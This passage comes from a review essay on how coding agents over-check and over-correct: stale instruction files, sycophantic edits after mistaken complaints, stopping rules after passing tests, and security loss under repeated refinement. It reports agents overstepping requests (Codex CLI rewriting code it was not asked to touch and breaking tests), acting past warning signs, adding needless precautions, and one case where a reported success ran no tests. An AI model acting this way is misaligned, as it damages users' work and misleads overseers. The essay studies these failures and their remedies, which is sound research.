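An agent can also judge sound work by the wrong standard, such as an outdated instruction file. Many projects have a file like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that records how to build the project and which coding conventions to follow. The scaffold gives this file to the agent at the start of every session, but developers often forget to update it when the code changes.

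Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file and the code disagreed. For example, the file might tell agents to report progress with Python's print function when every existing module used a logging system. The disagreements covered 16 kinds of convention, and each kind appeared in both directions, so a model's preference for one convention could not explain the results. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project.

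In the new code, 90% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file and 4% followed the existing code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. In one reply, it said the existing modules "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. It never rewrote those modules, but Codex CLI rewrote existing code in 20 of its 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files, although the user had only asked for a new feature. The researchers then ran the projects' original tests, which failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one project, the agent had replaced a named set of values called Column with plain text strings, as the file required, and the tests could no longer find Column.

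Of the three experiments, only this one ran tests to measure the damage from the agents' changes. It supports the last two links of a cascade, in which an agent "corrects" sound code and the correction breaks it. The evidence for the first two links is weak. The agents were reading the code to add to it, and nothing suggests that extra checking led to the rewrites. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 final replies, so its replies give no sign of an alarm for at least 18 of the rewrites.

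Whether the code was sound also depends on whether the file or the code was out of date. Xu and Wu designed the projects so that the file was out of date, but a team that had just adopted a new convention and not yet converted its old code would have the same mismatch. That team might want a rewrite, although the rewrite would still go beyond the request, and the old tests would need updating anyway.

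The remedy was one sentence in the user's own instruction file, which applies to every project. It tells the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. With this sentence, the agents followed the code in 91% of choices, neither agent rewrote anything, and the tests passed in all 160 runs, compared with 89% of runs without it. But when the documentation is right and the code is out of date, the sentence tells agents to copy the old code, a drawback the experiment could not reveal.

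Xu and Wu attribute the agents' behaviour to how models rank their sources. The scaffold presents the instruction file as an instruction, whereas the model receives the code as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to prioritise instructions over tool output so that malicious text on a web page cannot take control of an agent. The explanation is plausible and the remedy fits it, but the remedy's success is weak evidence for the explanation, because a clear instruction about this conflict would probably have worked whatever the cause.

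Rewriting the old code seems to be less common than following the outdated file. In 39 trials reported in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) found that agents always followed a written standard over code that contradicted it, but never changed that code. Their results also suggest that an outdated standard is worse than none. Agents wrote the better form in every decision when the standard was right, in 33% when they had only the code, and in none when the standard prescribed the worse form.

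Other outdated instructions only waste time. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three real instruction files, each naming a folder or file that had since moved. Agents fixed the planted bugs in nearly all of 732 runs, whether the outdated line was left in, corrected or removed. The clearest waste came from an outdated test command, which added about two commands to each of Sonnet 5.5's runs, an increase of a third. These instructions probably do less harm than outdated conventions because an agent sent to a missing folder soon finds that it isn't there. An outdated convention produces no such error, so an agent can apply it throughout a project before any test fails.

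The missing folder did cause the opposite problem. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated test command, its first check of the fix ran no tests, but the system reported success because of how the agent had written the command. The fixes happened to be right, but this check would also have passed a faulty one.

### Obedience or over-checking

One objection to all three experiments is that the agents were doing what they were told. A bug report implies that the user wants a fix, a request to fix any problems implies that there are some, and an instruction file prescribes how the code should look. If that fully explains the results, they came from obedience and action bias, and over-checking contributed little.

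The objection is largely right for FixedBench. With the same code and tools, changing the wording raised GPT-5.4 mini's rate of needless edits from 11.5% to 63.5%. Gloaguen and colleagues call the problem "task-level sycophancy", because the agent accepts the premise of the bug report. They suspect it comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change. An agent trained that way has little chance to learn that an empty patch can be the right answer.

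Agents also follow bad advice that the user offers only as an opinion. In *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), five models attempted standard tasks with a plausible but wrong suggestion added, such as a guess about which file contained the bug. On SWE-bench Verified, the suggestion lowered the models' success rates by 9–21% relative to their original level. The largest relative drop on any benchmark was 46.7%, when Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on a set of command-line tasks fell from 67% to 36%. A general warning about misleading suggestions only partly helped. These experiments did not involve damage to finished work.

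Obedience explains less of what happened in the review experiment. An agent told to fix any problems can obey by reporting that there are none. Wynter suggests that the agents took the instruction as a sign that problems existed. That may well be true, but they still had to decide what to change. Codex CLI's rewrites also went beyond obedience. The user had asked for a new feature, and Claude Code followed the same outdated files without changing the old code.

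Action bias also appears outside coding, although the headline figures overstate it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. In one version of each task the agent should act, and in the other a single changed detail meant it should refuse or ask a question. On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should act and 59.1% when they should hold back. Only Claude Opus 4.7 was right more often when it should hold back than when it should act. But in about 18% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it took no harmful action and failed only because it did not say it was declining. If those runs counted as restraint, most of the gap would disappear.

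The remaining failures resemble the needless edits in FixedBench. Several agents cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In some tasks, the warning sign appeared only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent carried on after receiving the sign in a tool's output.

The most direct evidence on obedience comes from mistaken complaints about finished or partly finished work. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026), a simulated user told coding agents that something was wrong without naming a failing case. The agents, all based on Google's Gemini models, made needless edits after 56–80% of these complaints. In a separate test, agents reviewed fixed patches. Complaints carried almost no information but greatly lowered the agents' confidence, by about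 as much when the code was right as when it was wrong.

Bui's results also suggest that an agent's earlier checks can protect sound work. When agents recorded what they had verified and how sure they were before reading the complaint, needless edits fell to 23–50%. In a similar test on reports, writing the same record after reading the complaint brought less than a quarter of the benefit. Simply telling an agent to stand firm, like permitting it to do nothing, can leave real bugs unfixed. With such rules, one model left the code unchanged after 54–70% of valid bug reports.

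Most of the needless edits did not break the thing the user had complained about. In the interactive coding tests for which Bui reports breakage, agents edited the code after 58–80% of the mistaken complaints, but a working requirement stopped working after only 0–11% of them. At worst, that is about one broken requirement for every six needless edits. When a simulated reviewer challenged finished patches and hidden tests were used to check who was right, agents broke the challenged requirement in 9–21% of cases. Bui works at Google and tested no other company's models, and real users usually give more detail than these simulated ones did. Still, the figures are a reason not to treat every needless edit as damage when interpreting the edit rates from FixedBench and Wynter's sound changes.

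## Whether further corrections repair more than they break

Bui's tests with mistaken complaints suggest that most needless edits leave the code working. But the fourth premise compares harm with benefit, so repairs count too. A patch that passes the agent's own tests may still be faulty, and further checking may lead the agent to fix it.

Yang and colleagues counted how often further corrections repaired or broke a patch in about 6,000 replayed runs by eight open models on SWE-bench Verified tasks. They compared the patch an agent had when its own tests first passed with the one it submitted.

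### After the first passing test

They ran their main model, Qwen3.6-27B, in both mini-SWE-agent and the larger SWE-agent. In 60% of the mini-SWE-agent runs, the model ran the project's tests and they passed. It then ran 18 more commands, mostly further tests, new test scripts and tidying up, which accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. In 80–87% of those runs, it submitted the patch it already had when the tests passed.

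When the same model ran in SWE-agent, its tests passed in 90% of runs. Two-thirds of the cost of those runs came after the tests had passed, and the model changed the patch again in nearly half of them. Across 386 runs, 24 patches that failed the hidden tests when the model's tests first passed went on to pass them by the end, while 3 went from passing to failing, so repairs outnumbered breakages by eight to one. The model changed the patch after its tests passed in about 150 runs, so most of these changes did not affect whether the patch passed the hidden tests.

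For this model and scaffold, the fourth premise is false. It could become true for a better agent, because an agent whose patches are nearly always right has little left to repair. Hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs in which the agent's own tests had passed. Applied to the SWE-agent runs, that means further work repaired roughly 24 of 100 faulty patches (24%) and broke 3 of 240 sound ones (1.2%). If a share $b$ of patches is faulty when the agent's tests pass, repairs and breakages balance when

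$$0.24\,b=0.012\,(1-b),\qquad\text{so}\qquad b\approx 5\%.$$

Further work would do net harm only if fewer than about 5% of the patches were faulty. The true threshold could be several times higher or lower, since the estimate depends on three broken patches. For the models that corrected their reasoning without tools, the equivalent threshold was 64%, so being able to run tests probably makes a large difference.

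### What a stopping rule gives up

Yang and colleagues also used the recordings to test rules that end a run early. Under one rule, the agent submits its patch as soon as its tests pass. Under a more cautious rule, it waits until they have passed twice on the same patch. Neither rule changes what the agent does before it stops, so a recording shows which patch it would have submitted. They estimate that detecting a two-point change in the share of tasks solved requires 56 tasks with recorded runs but about 1,200 with fresh runs, more than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

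They split the effect of a rule into three factors:

$$\Delta Q=-\,r\,u\,\delta.$$

$\Delta Q$ is the change in the share of tasks solved when runs are subject to the stopping rule instead of always continuing to the end. The rule stops a share $r$ of runs (unrelated to the $r$ in the earlier formula for net harm). In a share $u$ of those stopped runs, the agent would have gone on to change the patch. The net repair, $\delta$, is the share of those changes that would have repaired the patch minus the share that would have broken it.

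Out of 1,000 runs of Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent, the cautious rule stops 880 ($r=0.88$). In 40% of those, or 352, the agent would have changed the patch later ($u=0.40$). Net repair is 0.08, so the later changes would have produced about 28 more working patches than they broke. Stopping therefore lowers the share of runs that end with a working patch by about 2.8 percentage points.

In mini-SWE-agent, the rule lost only 0.3 points because the agent changed its patch in just 10% of the stopped runs. Each change was about as useful as in SWE-agent, with net repair almost the same at 0.07, but SWE-agent led the model to make far more changes.

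The table shows how the cautious rule performed.

| Model and scaffold | Tasks | Runs | Cost saved | Change in tasks solved (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, mini-SWE-agent | Used to design the rule | 712 | 17.5% | +0.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, mini-SWE-agent | New tasks, same projects | 230 | 23.1% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, mini-SWE-agent | Seven new projects | 156 | 17.6% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, mini-SWE-agent | Repeat runs of both new sets | 386 | 22.8% | −1.0 |
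| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-agent | Both new sets | 386 | 54.2% | −2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent | New tasks, same projects | 229 | 13.5% | +0.9 |

The first four rows add up to a net loss of about five solved runs out of 1,484. The rule gained a little on the tasks used to design it, probably in part because the researchers had seen those runs when they chose it. The 386 repeat runs are the better test. The team had decided beforehand to call the rule harmless only if the data ruled out a loss of more than two points. The estimated loss was one point, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a loss of more than two. The rule therefore saves money, but its effect on quality is uncertain.

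In mini-SWE-agent, submitting at the first pass saved 24–31% and lowered the share of tasks solved by up to 3.9 points. In SWE-agent, it saved 59.9% and lowered the share by 5.4 points. Waiting for more passes in SWE-agent kept raising the share solved up to the fourth pass, but each extra solved task took the equivalent of 0.8 to 8.4 million input tokens. On 178 of the mini-SWE-agent tasks, waiting for another pass never changed the share solved by more than 0.1 points.

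### The model that did better when stopped

DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the only model in the study whose later changes clearly appear to have done net harm. Its net repair was −0.20 after the first pass on a patch and −0.18 after the second. Stopping raised its share of tasks solved by 1.7 and 0.9 points respectively.

In 229 runs, 1.7 points is about four runs, and 0.9 points is about two. The formula implies that the model changed its patch after the first pass in only about 20 runs, so chance could easily account for the negative sign. A third rule lets the agent finish, but if the agent changed the patch after its last passing test, the rule submits the version that passed. This raised DeepSeek's result by 2.6 points, or about six runs, which gives the finding some support, but it raised Qwen3.6-27B's by at most 0.4 points. Some agents may well damage their work after a passing test, but six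 runs by one model are weak evidence of it.

Most of the other models add little evidence. Qwen3.8-27B had a net repair of 0.24 after its first pass, the highest that Yang and colleagues report. For four others, the project's tests passed in at most 6% of runs, so the rules had almost nothing to stop. All eight models are open and ran with extended reasoning switched off where possible, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial agents.

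The team's original scoring had made later work look more harmful because it ignored edits that the agent had "staged", or marked for the next commit, so some finished patches looked empty and counted as failures. In one set of 414 runs stopped at the first pass, the original scoring counted 11 patches that later broke and only 3 that were later repaired. On the repeat runs, correcting the error changed the cautious rule's estimated effect from no loss to a one-point loss. It also reduced the benefit of going back to the last patch that had passed from 1.3 points to 0.3, which means most of the apparent late damage to those patches was a scoring error.

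### Telling, asking and training an agent to stop

Changing the agent's instructions did little to shorten the runs. Yang and colleagues replaced mini-SWE-agent's standard step of testing edge cases with an instruction to submit once the fix worked and the relevant tests passed. Cost fell by 8.4%, and runs became about one step shorter. The external rule then cut the remaining cost by 36%, so the standard instruction explains only a small part of the extra work.

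The researchers also paused the agent at its first passing test and asked whether it would submit now. Across 439 pauses, the agent said yes only 6–7% of the time. Usually it ran another check without answering. In 61–72% of the cases where it went on, its patch already passed the hidden tests.

The other 28–39% of patches were still wrong, so the agents had some reason to continue, but continuing seldom fixed them. In mini-SWE-agent, only 2–6% of runs with a passing test later went from a faulty patch to a working one.

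A second copy of the model, which saw only the bug report, the patch and the test result, did somewhat better as a judge. Stopping when it approved a patch saved 14.0% at a loss of half a point, but the cautious rule saved 20.8% on the same runs for the same loss. The judge was too strict and requested more work on 160 of 272 patches that already passed the hidden tests.

Training the agent to stop worked better. The researchers took the agent's own runs, cut them where its tests had passed twice on the same patch, and trained it to submit at that point. The training data contained 215 examples of stopping and 896 of the agent continuing as usual at earlier points. They trained the agent six times with different random settings, because a single training run can do well by chance. On average, the trained agents cost 30% less and solved 1.2 points fewer tasks, with results ranging from 3.1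 points fewer to 1.2 points more. As with the rule, the researchers could not rule out a loss of more than two points.

The timing of the stopping examples mattered a lot. When trained on examples that stopped at random earlier commands, the agent learned to give up and solved only 2.2% of tasks. Examples that matched the rule's timing but did not follow a passing test led to results 14.6 points worse than the proper examples did. Training on the same runs without any stopping examples saved nothing.

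Better labels did not remove the loss in SWE-agent. Training on the cautious rule cut the cost by 56.9% but lost 3.2 points. The researchers then used hidden tests on the training tasks to mark the first passing test at which the patch was correct. An agent trained to stop there lost 4.5 points. It probably learned to stop early on both correct and faulty patches because nothing it could see distinguished a pass on one from a pass on the other.

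### Edits after the tests pass

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) analysed runs by 18 stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, in GitHub's Copilot CLI. In 4,860 of 6,728 runs on SWE-bench Verified, the agent reached a point where all of its own tests passed. It kept editing in 62% of those runs, although 97.3% of the patches that the researchers could grade at that point already passed the benchmark's tests.

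The figure suggests that almost all the later edits were unnecessary, but the study includes only successful runs. It therefore kept runs in which an agent repaired a faulty patch and excluded those in which an agent broke a working patch and submitted the broken version. As a result, the remaining 2.7%, or 83 patches, are all repairs, and the study cannot show how many breakages there were to compare with them.

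In the study, 2,939 patches worked both before and after the later edits. Only 208 of them (7%) had a change to the program's source code. Half had changes only to tests, documentation or configuration, and in the remaining 43% the agent undid its own edits. Most of the later edits could not have damaged the program, at least in runs that ended well.

Some of the extra edits are also useful in ways that the hidden tests don't measure. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in patched code to see which tests would catch them. Tests that the agents had added or edited caught 68% of the bugs, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files. They also caught 23% of the bugs that the benchmark's own tests missed. Some of these tests date from before the first full pass, but stopping there would presumably have lost others. Yang and colleagues' comparison doesn't count such tests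 as a benefit.

Repeated correction doesn't seem to be the main source of unneeded code either. The researchers removed each block of changed code in turn and reran the benchmark's tests. By this standard, about 11% of the code blocks in an average patch were unneeded. The agent wrote 83% of the unneeded blocks while applying its fix and 11% during later revisions. In the runs where the agent kept editing, going back to the first full pass would have raised the average share of needed code only from 70% to 71%.

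### Clean-up that breaks working patches

Goel and colleagues then tried to remove the unneeded code without using the benchmark's tests, which a real user would not have. Every patch already worked, so they were also testing what happens when sound work is corrected.

In a self-audit, the researchers asked a model to justify each part of a finished patch and removed the parts it could not justify. The auditor was the model that had written the patch or a close relative. About two-thirds of the removed code was unneeded, but this was only about a third of all the unneeded code. When the researchers retested the trimmed patches, 1.8% no longer worked.

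The other method used a script that removed one block of code at a time and left it out if the agent's own tests still passed. This found about two-thirds of the unneeded code, but only 86.6% of the patches still worked afterwards. Requiring the project's existing tests to pass as well raised that to 89.1%, which still left about 270 of the 2,495 patches broken.

The script produced short verification cascades. It treated a passing test as evidence that a block was unnecessary, and more than half of its deletions removed needed code. Most of that code handled cases that neither the agent's tests nor the project's tests covered. Another round of the same tests would have found nothing wrong, because the deletions had already passed them.

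The self-audit probably did less damage because it removed less and because the model could consider what the code was for. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, since the methods covered different sets of patches. Both methods could correct code only by deleting it, so the percentages do not show how often an agent would break a patch if it could choose to rewrite the code or leave it alone.

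### Seventeen audits of one change

A chain of corrections can grow longer when an agent audits the same work many times. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes an unusually long example. The task was to let an AI request continue after the user closed its window. The program had about 718,000 lines and was built on the assumption that the window stayed open. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a specification, revised it over 14 rounds and then wrote the code. It then audited the code against the specification in 17 separate sessions and corrected the problems it found.

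The audits led to 116 corrections. The counts for successive sessions were 10, 12, 9, 21, 2, 7, 8, 13, 6, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 10, 0 and 0. Abenhaïm had the agent stop after two audits in a row found nothing. Nobody ran the program by hand until then, and neither that run nor about thirty later sessions revealed a bug. The whole operation, including an earlier stage of the work, took three days and cost $2,430.

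If each round of corrections had created more faults than it removed, the number of faults would probably not have settled at zero. The case is therefore mild evidence that long correction loops do not tend to run out of control.

The report gives little evidence of how many corrections were needed, because it does not separate original faults from those that earlier corrections introduced. The rise from 4 to 10 findings in the fifteenth audit might reflect faults introduced by corrections, or that session may have examined the code more thoroughly. Two audits by one model that found nothing are also weak evidence that the code is sound, since repeated checks by the same model tend to agree. The report does not compare the process with a shorter one, and Abenhaïm's company sells the agent.

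*FormaTheoria* (2026) also doesn't establish whether a reviewer's objections were right. In that project, one AI agent translated mathematical texts into Lean, a proof language similar to Coq, and another reviewed the results. The reviewer sent 11 of 14 sections back at least once. The paper notes that this shows only that the reviewer affected the work.

### Security flaws from repeated refinement

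In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) drew attention to the claim that repeated refinement makes code worse. They took ten pieces of C and Java code that scanners and experts had judged secure, and had GPT-4o revise each one ten times under each of four kinds of instruction. They reported 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. The original code had none, so that percentage must compare the fifth round with an early revision.

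The researchers counted 158 vulnerabilities when they asked for new features, 124 when they asked for speed, 67 when they asked for unspecified improvements and 38 when they asked for better security. Only the request for better security resembles a check. GPT-4o had to look for weaknesses in code that had no known ones, and it sometimes added unnecessary layers of encryption or validation that had their own flaws.

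Those cases come close to verification cascades, but the design could not test whether correction does more harm than good. There were no faults to repair at the start, so security could only stay the same or get worse. GPT-4o is also an old model by 2026 standards.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) later found a similar result with the same model in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*. Of 96 sequences of ten revisions, 43.7% ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with. Explicit instructions to strengthen security reduced this share only to 28.6%. The researchers then rejected any revision in which a security scanner found a new flaw. This extra check raised the share of sequences that lost protection in ways the scanner could not detect, such as a deleted input check, from 12.5% to 20.8%.

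Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, tested something closer to ordinary correction. Their models wrote Terraform code, which describes the servers, storage and permissions a company rents from a cloud provider. A security scanner listed the rules the code broke, and the model tried to fix the violations, for up to five rounds. The average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% initially to 83.4% after the fourth round, then fell to 82.6% after the fifth. The drop may only reflect which cases remained, because code that passed every check left the loop.

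The repairs also did some damage. In 13.8% of the 5,968 sequences, at least one security check that had passed later failed. Many of these cases are ambiguous because a single check can apply to several parts of the code. If a model rewrites a file with two storage areas and one of them loses its encryption, the encryption check both passes and fails. When the researchers counted only checks that went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere, the figure fell to 3.3%. That count would miss the storage area that lost its encryption, so the real rate is probably between the two.

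About 37% of the failures in the broader count disappeared in a later round. Rounds in which a check got worse also had larger rewrites, with an average of 140 lines changed, compared with 54 in the others. Overall, though, the loop repaired more than it broke, even with two models that were already old, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large. There was a lot to repair because more than a quarter of the checks failed at the start, and the scanner gave each round a specific fault to work on.

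### Corrections that overshoot

Some loops go wrong because fixing one kind of error causes the opposite kind. In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) studied a system that rewrites its own instructions. Llama 3.1 70B read medical notes and decided whether each mentioned a certain symptom. Other agents examined its mistakes on 200 notes and revised the instructions, and the researchers measured the results on another 200.

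The scores below are F1, which combines sensitivity with precision and runs from 0 to 1.

| Symptom | Share of notes with it | First round | Seventh round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| "Brain fog" after covid | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 |

For brain fog, sensitivity swung between 0% and 100%. The system tightened its instructions to avoid false alarms, began to miss real cases, loosened the instructions too far and then tightened them again. The symptom was rare, with only about six real cases in each half of the data, so a few notes could make the next revision much stricter or much looser.

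The decline was less steady than the table suggests. The score for shortness of breath was 0.76 in the sixth round, then fell to 0.41 in the seventh, so a loop of six rounds would have shown a slight gain. The results are good evidence that the last version can be much worse than an earlier one, but weaker evidence that quality falls with each round. The revisions also responded to real errors, so they were not verification cascades in the strict sense.

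*From Tool to Teammate* (2026) reports a much smaller decline in a similar task, in which OpenAI's Codex refined its rules for labelling conversations between students and tutors. Agreement with the correct labels peaked at 0.93 in the seventh version and fell to 0.91 by the tenth, because rules that fixed some errors introduced others.

One of two remedies Cagan and colleagues tried was a "guiding agent" that told the system to change direction whenever a round brought no improvement. For brain fog, this raised the score on the notes used for revision to 0.47, but the score on the other notes fell to zero. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a summary by the same group, attributes the failure to swings that grew larger. The paper reports smaller swings on the notes used for revision and attributes the failure to overfitting, in which the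 instructions fit those notes too closely.

The other remedy ran all seven rounds, then picked the one with the best score on the notes used for revision. This avoided the collapse, but it chose the first round for all three symptoms, so the six later rounds added nothing. The second round would have been a better choice for brain fog, with a score of 0.44 instead of 0.25, but six cases were too few to show that.

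## Design choices that damp cascades

An agent whose check reports a fault has to decide whether to change anything. Doctors face the same decision when a test suggests a disease without proving it. In the 1970s, the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease has to be before treatment makes sense, a probability that doctors call the treatment threshold. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the calculation. Let $B$ be how much a sick patient gains from the treatment and $H$ how much it harms a healthy one. If the patient is sick with probability $p$, treatment brings an average gain of $pB$ and an average loss of $(1-p)H$, so it is worthwhile only if

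$$p>\frac{H}{H+B}.$$

If the harm of correcting sound work ($H$) equals the benefit of correcting faulty work ($B$), an agent should act on an alarm only when it is more likely true than false. When the probability that the work is faulty ($p$) is 10%, only 41% of the alarms from the terminal agents' average check are true, so the agent should not change anything yet.

If a second, equally good check whose errors are independent of the first's also reports a fault, the probability that the patch is faulty rises to about 82%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 patches, 100 of them faulty, under three rules. The percentages are calculated from unrounded figures.

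| When the agent changes a patch | Faulty patches changed | Sound patches changed | Share of changes that were warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single check raises an alarm | 61 | 88 | 41% |
| Both of two checks raise an alarm | 38 | 9 | 82% |
| Either of two checks raises an alarm | 85 | 167 | 34% |

A second check can damp a cascade or make it worse, depending on how the agent combines the two results. With one check, the agent changes 88 sound patches. If it acts only when both checks raise an alarm, it changes 9, but it catches only 38% of the faults instead of 61%. If it acts when either check raises an alarm, it changes 167 sound patches.

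When only one of two checks reports a fault, the probability of a fault is 23%. Acting on that report makes sense if the benefit of a needed correction is more than about 3.3 times the harm of a needless one. A security flaw in a payment system might meet that threshold, but an untidy log message would not.

### What a needless correction costs

For ordinary code, the threshold is probably well below 50%. In Bui's interactive coding tests, at most about one needless edit in six broke something that had worked, while the terminal agents repaired 49% of the errors they detected. If breaking a feature does as much harm as repairing one does good, $H$ is about 0.17 and $B$ about 0.49, which puts the threshold at 25%, so an alarm with a 41% chance of being true is worth acting on. The values of $H$ and $B$ come from different models and tasks, so this is only a rough guide, but it fits Yang and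 colleagues' finding that later changes usually repaired more patches than they broke.

The threshold also depends on what the user cares about. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. If a user minds a newly broken feature twice as much as an unrepaired one, $H$ doubles and the threshold rises from 25% to about 40%, which is almost equal to the alarm's reliability.

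Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors have made little use of the model, partly because its calculated thresholds often look implausibly far from the ones they follow in practice. The model also assumes that no further test is available, whereas an agent can nearly always run another.

### When to check again

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease, which determine whether a doctor should test, treat or do neither. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should do neither, because even a positive result would not make treatment worthwhile. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. The doctor should test only when the probability is between the two, and use the result to decide whether to treat.

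With the terminal agents' average check and equal $H$ and $B$, and ignoring the resources checking uses, a single check is worth running only when the probability of a fault is between about 14% and 70%. If 10% of patches are faulty, a check is therefore not worth running unless a second can follow it. A pass lowers the probability of a fault to about 5%, and the agent should stop. An alarm raises it to 41%, so the agent should check again and correct the patch if the second check also raises an alarm.

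After an alarm followed by a pass, the probability is 23%, still between the thresholds, so a third check would be worthwhile. Even a sensible rule can produce a long string of checks when checking has no drawbacks. In this case, the agent should stop if the drawbacks of another check exceed about 7% of the benefit of a needed correction.

These figures all depend on the checks being independent, and a model that repeats its own verdict adds little new evidence. When Samanta and colleagues required nine verdicts from one model to agree, repairs fell almost as much as damage did. Similarly, the emergency team would have learned little by running the diluted blood sample through the machine again. A different kind of check should do better, such as running the program on the input that supposedly fails or reading the code that depends on the suspect function.

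### Running fewer checks

*Stopping the Flood* (Chandrashekar, Fendrick and Ganguli, 2021) describes two ways to reduce cascades of care. One is to avoid the unnecessary tests that start them, and the other is to slow a cascade once it has begun. Most efforts have taken the first approach, mainly by telling doctors and patients which tests have little value, and have had only modest success. This approach also cannot prevent the many cascades that start with an appropriate test.

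Screening programmes can schedule fewer tests instead of relying on each doctor's restraint. Ho and colleagues estimated that having a mammogram every two years instead of every year nearly halved the chance of a needless biopsy recommendation. However, a cancer that appears soon after one mammogram may grow for an extra year before the next.

In ParanoiaEval, Luo and colleagues found that stating a limit cut agents' excess work by about two-thirds on average, and by 68.7 percentage points for one model. Recording a user's decision, such as permission to delete a file permanently, cut needless precautions from 54.0% of runs to 19.3%. Evidence that a failure could not happen, often found in the project's files, had a smaller effect, reducing them from 39.2% to 30.2%. A user who wants less checking should therefore probably state the limit in the request.

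ParanoiaEval cannot show how many errors a limit lets through, because its designers made sure that the stated amount of work was enough. Real users sometimes set the limit too low. The best evidence of the resulting harm comes from experiments that cut checking whether or not it was still needed. Suppressing every recheck lowered accuracy in mathematics, and stopping after two passing test runs made SWE-agent fail some tasks it would otherwise have solved. An early version of the training that led to ForkDPO also taught a model to skip checks the user had requested.

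Yang and colleagues calculated that a perfect stopping rule in SWE-agent, with access to the hidden test results, would save 57% of the cost without losing any solved tasks. Their cautious rule achieved 95% of that saving, but its solve rate was 4.4 points lower than the perfect rule's because it had no way to distinguish reliable passing tests from unreliable ones.

### Raising fewer false alarms

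American radiologists now use stricter criteria for a positive lung scan, known as Lung-RADS. A solid lump on a first scan generally has to measure at least 6 mm, up from 4 mm in the National Lung Screening Trial, and a lump that has not grown no longer counts as positive. Pinsky and colleagues reported in 2015 that if the trial had used these criteria, false alarms would have fallen from 26.6% to 12.8% of people without cancer in the first round, and from 21.8% to 5.3% in later rounds. Sensitivity would also have fallen, from 93.5% to 84.9% in the first round and from 93.8% to 78.6% in later rounds.

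Making a check stricter about what counts as a fault always involves this trade-off, but making it more accurate need not. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* describes a way to train agents to check better. A weaker model works on a task until it has a complete solution, right or wrong. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, then takes over, checks the solution, repairs any fault it finds and checks again. The weaker model trains on the checks and repairs from runs that ended in success.

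The method raised the success rates of three Qwen3.5 models on TerminalBench by 9.7 to 16.9 points. With better checking, the share of runs in which an agent corrected a wrong solution rose by 5.6 to 9.7 points, while fewer than 2% of runs went from right to wrong. The agents also took 12–36% fewer turns, although they wrote much more in each one. But the study doesn't report a false-alarm rate for the trained agents, and the smallest model lost 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified.

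It seems to matter whose mistakes the weaker model learns to check. When the same models trained on GLM-5.2's entire runs instead, they improved less on TerminalBench and lost 6 to 26 points on SWE-bench Verified. A strong model probably makes different errors from the ones a weak model must find in its own work.

### Keeping an alarm from becoming a correction

Hospital patients often have harmless bacteria in their urine, and doctors who see a positive urine culture tend to prescribe antibiotics. Leis and colleagues reported in 2014 on a hospital laboratory that stopped sending out positive results automatically for inpatients without a catheter. A doctor who strongly suspected an infection could still phone for the result. The share of patients with harmless bacteria who received antibiotics fell from 48% to 12%. The study found no untreated infections, but it was too small to rule out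 rare ones.

A milder measure, tested in the LIRE trial and discussed in *Stopping the Flood*, did not reduce later care for the spine. The trial added a note to spine scan reports giving the share of healthy people of the same age and sex who have the same abnormality. Clinics adopted the notes in random order, which allowed a fair comparison. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest the notes failed because doctors found it hard to apply a population average to an individual patient and because the notes gave no advice on what to do next.

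The laboratory changed what happened if the doctor did nothing, whereas the spine notes only argued against the usual next step. That may explain the different results, though the two studies also concerned very different illnesses. Ganguli recommends giving doctors and patients an alternative to the next test, such as watchful waiting. The doctor who heard the healthy man's heart murmur could have told him it was almost certainly harmless and agreed with him to investigate only if he developed symptoms.

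Agents also need an acceptable option other than making a correction. In FixedBench, Gloaguen and colleagues gave agents permission to report that a bug was gone and change nothing. Even when agents lacked the project's history and had to install the software themselves, this permission cut needless edits from 50% to 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 47.5% to 15% for GPT-5.4 mini.

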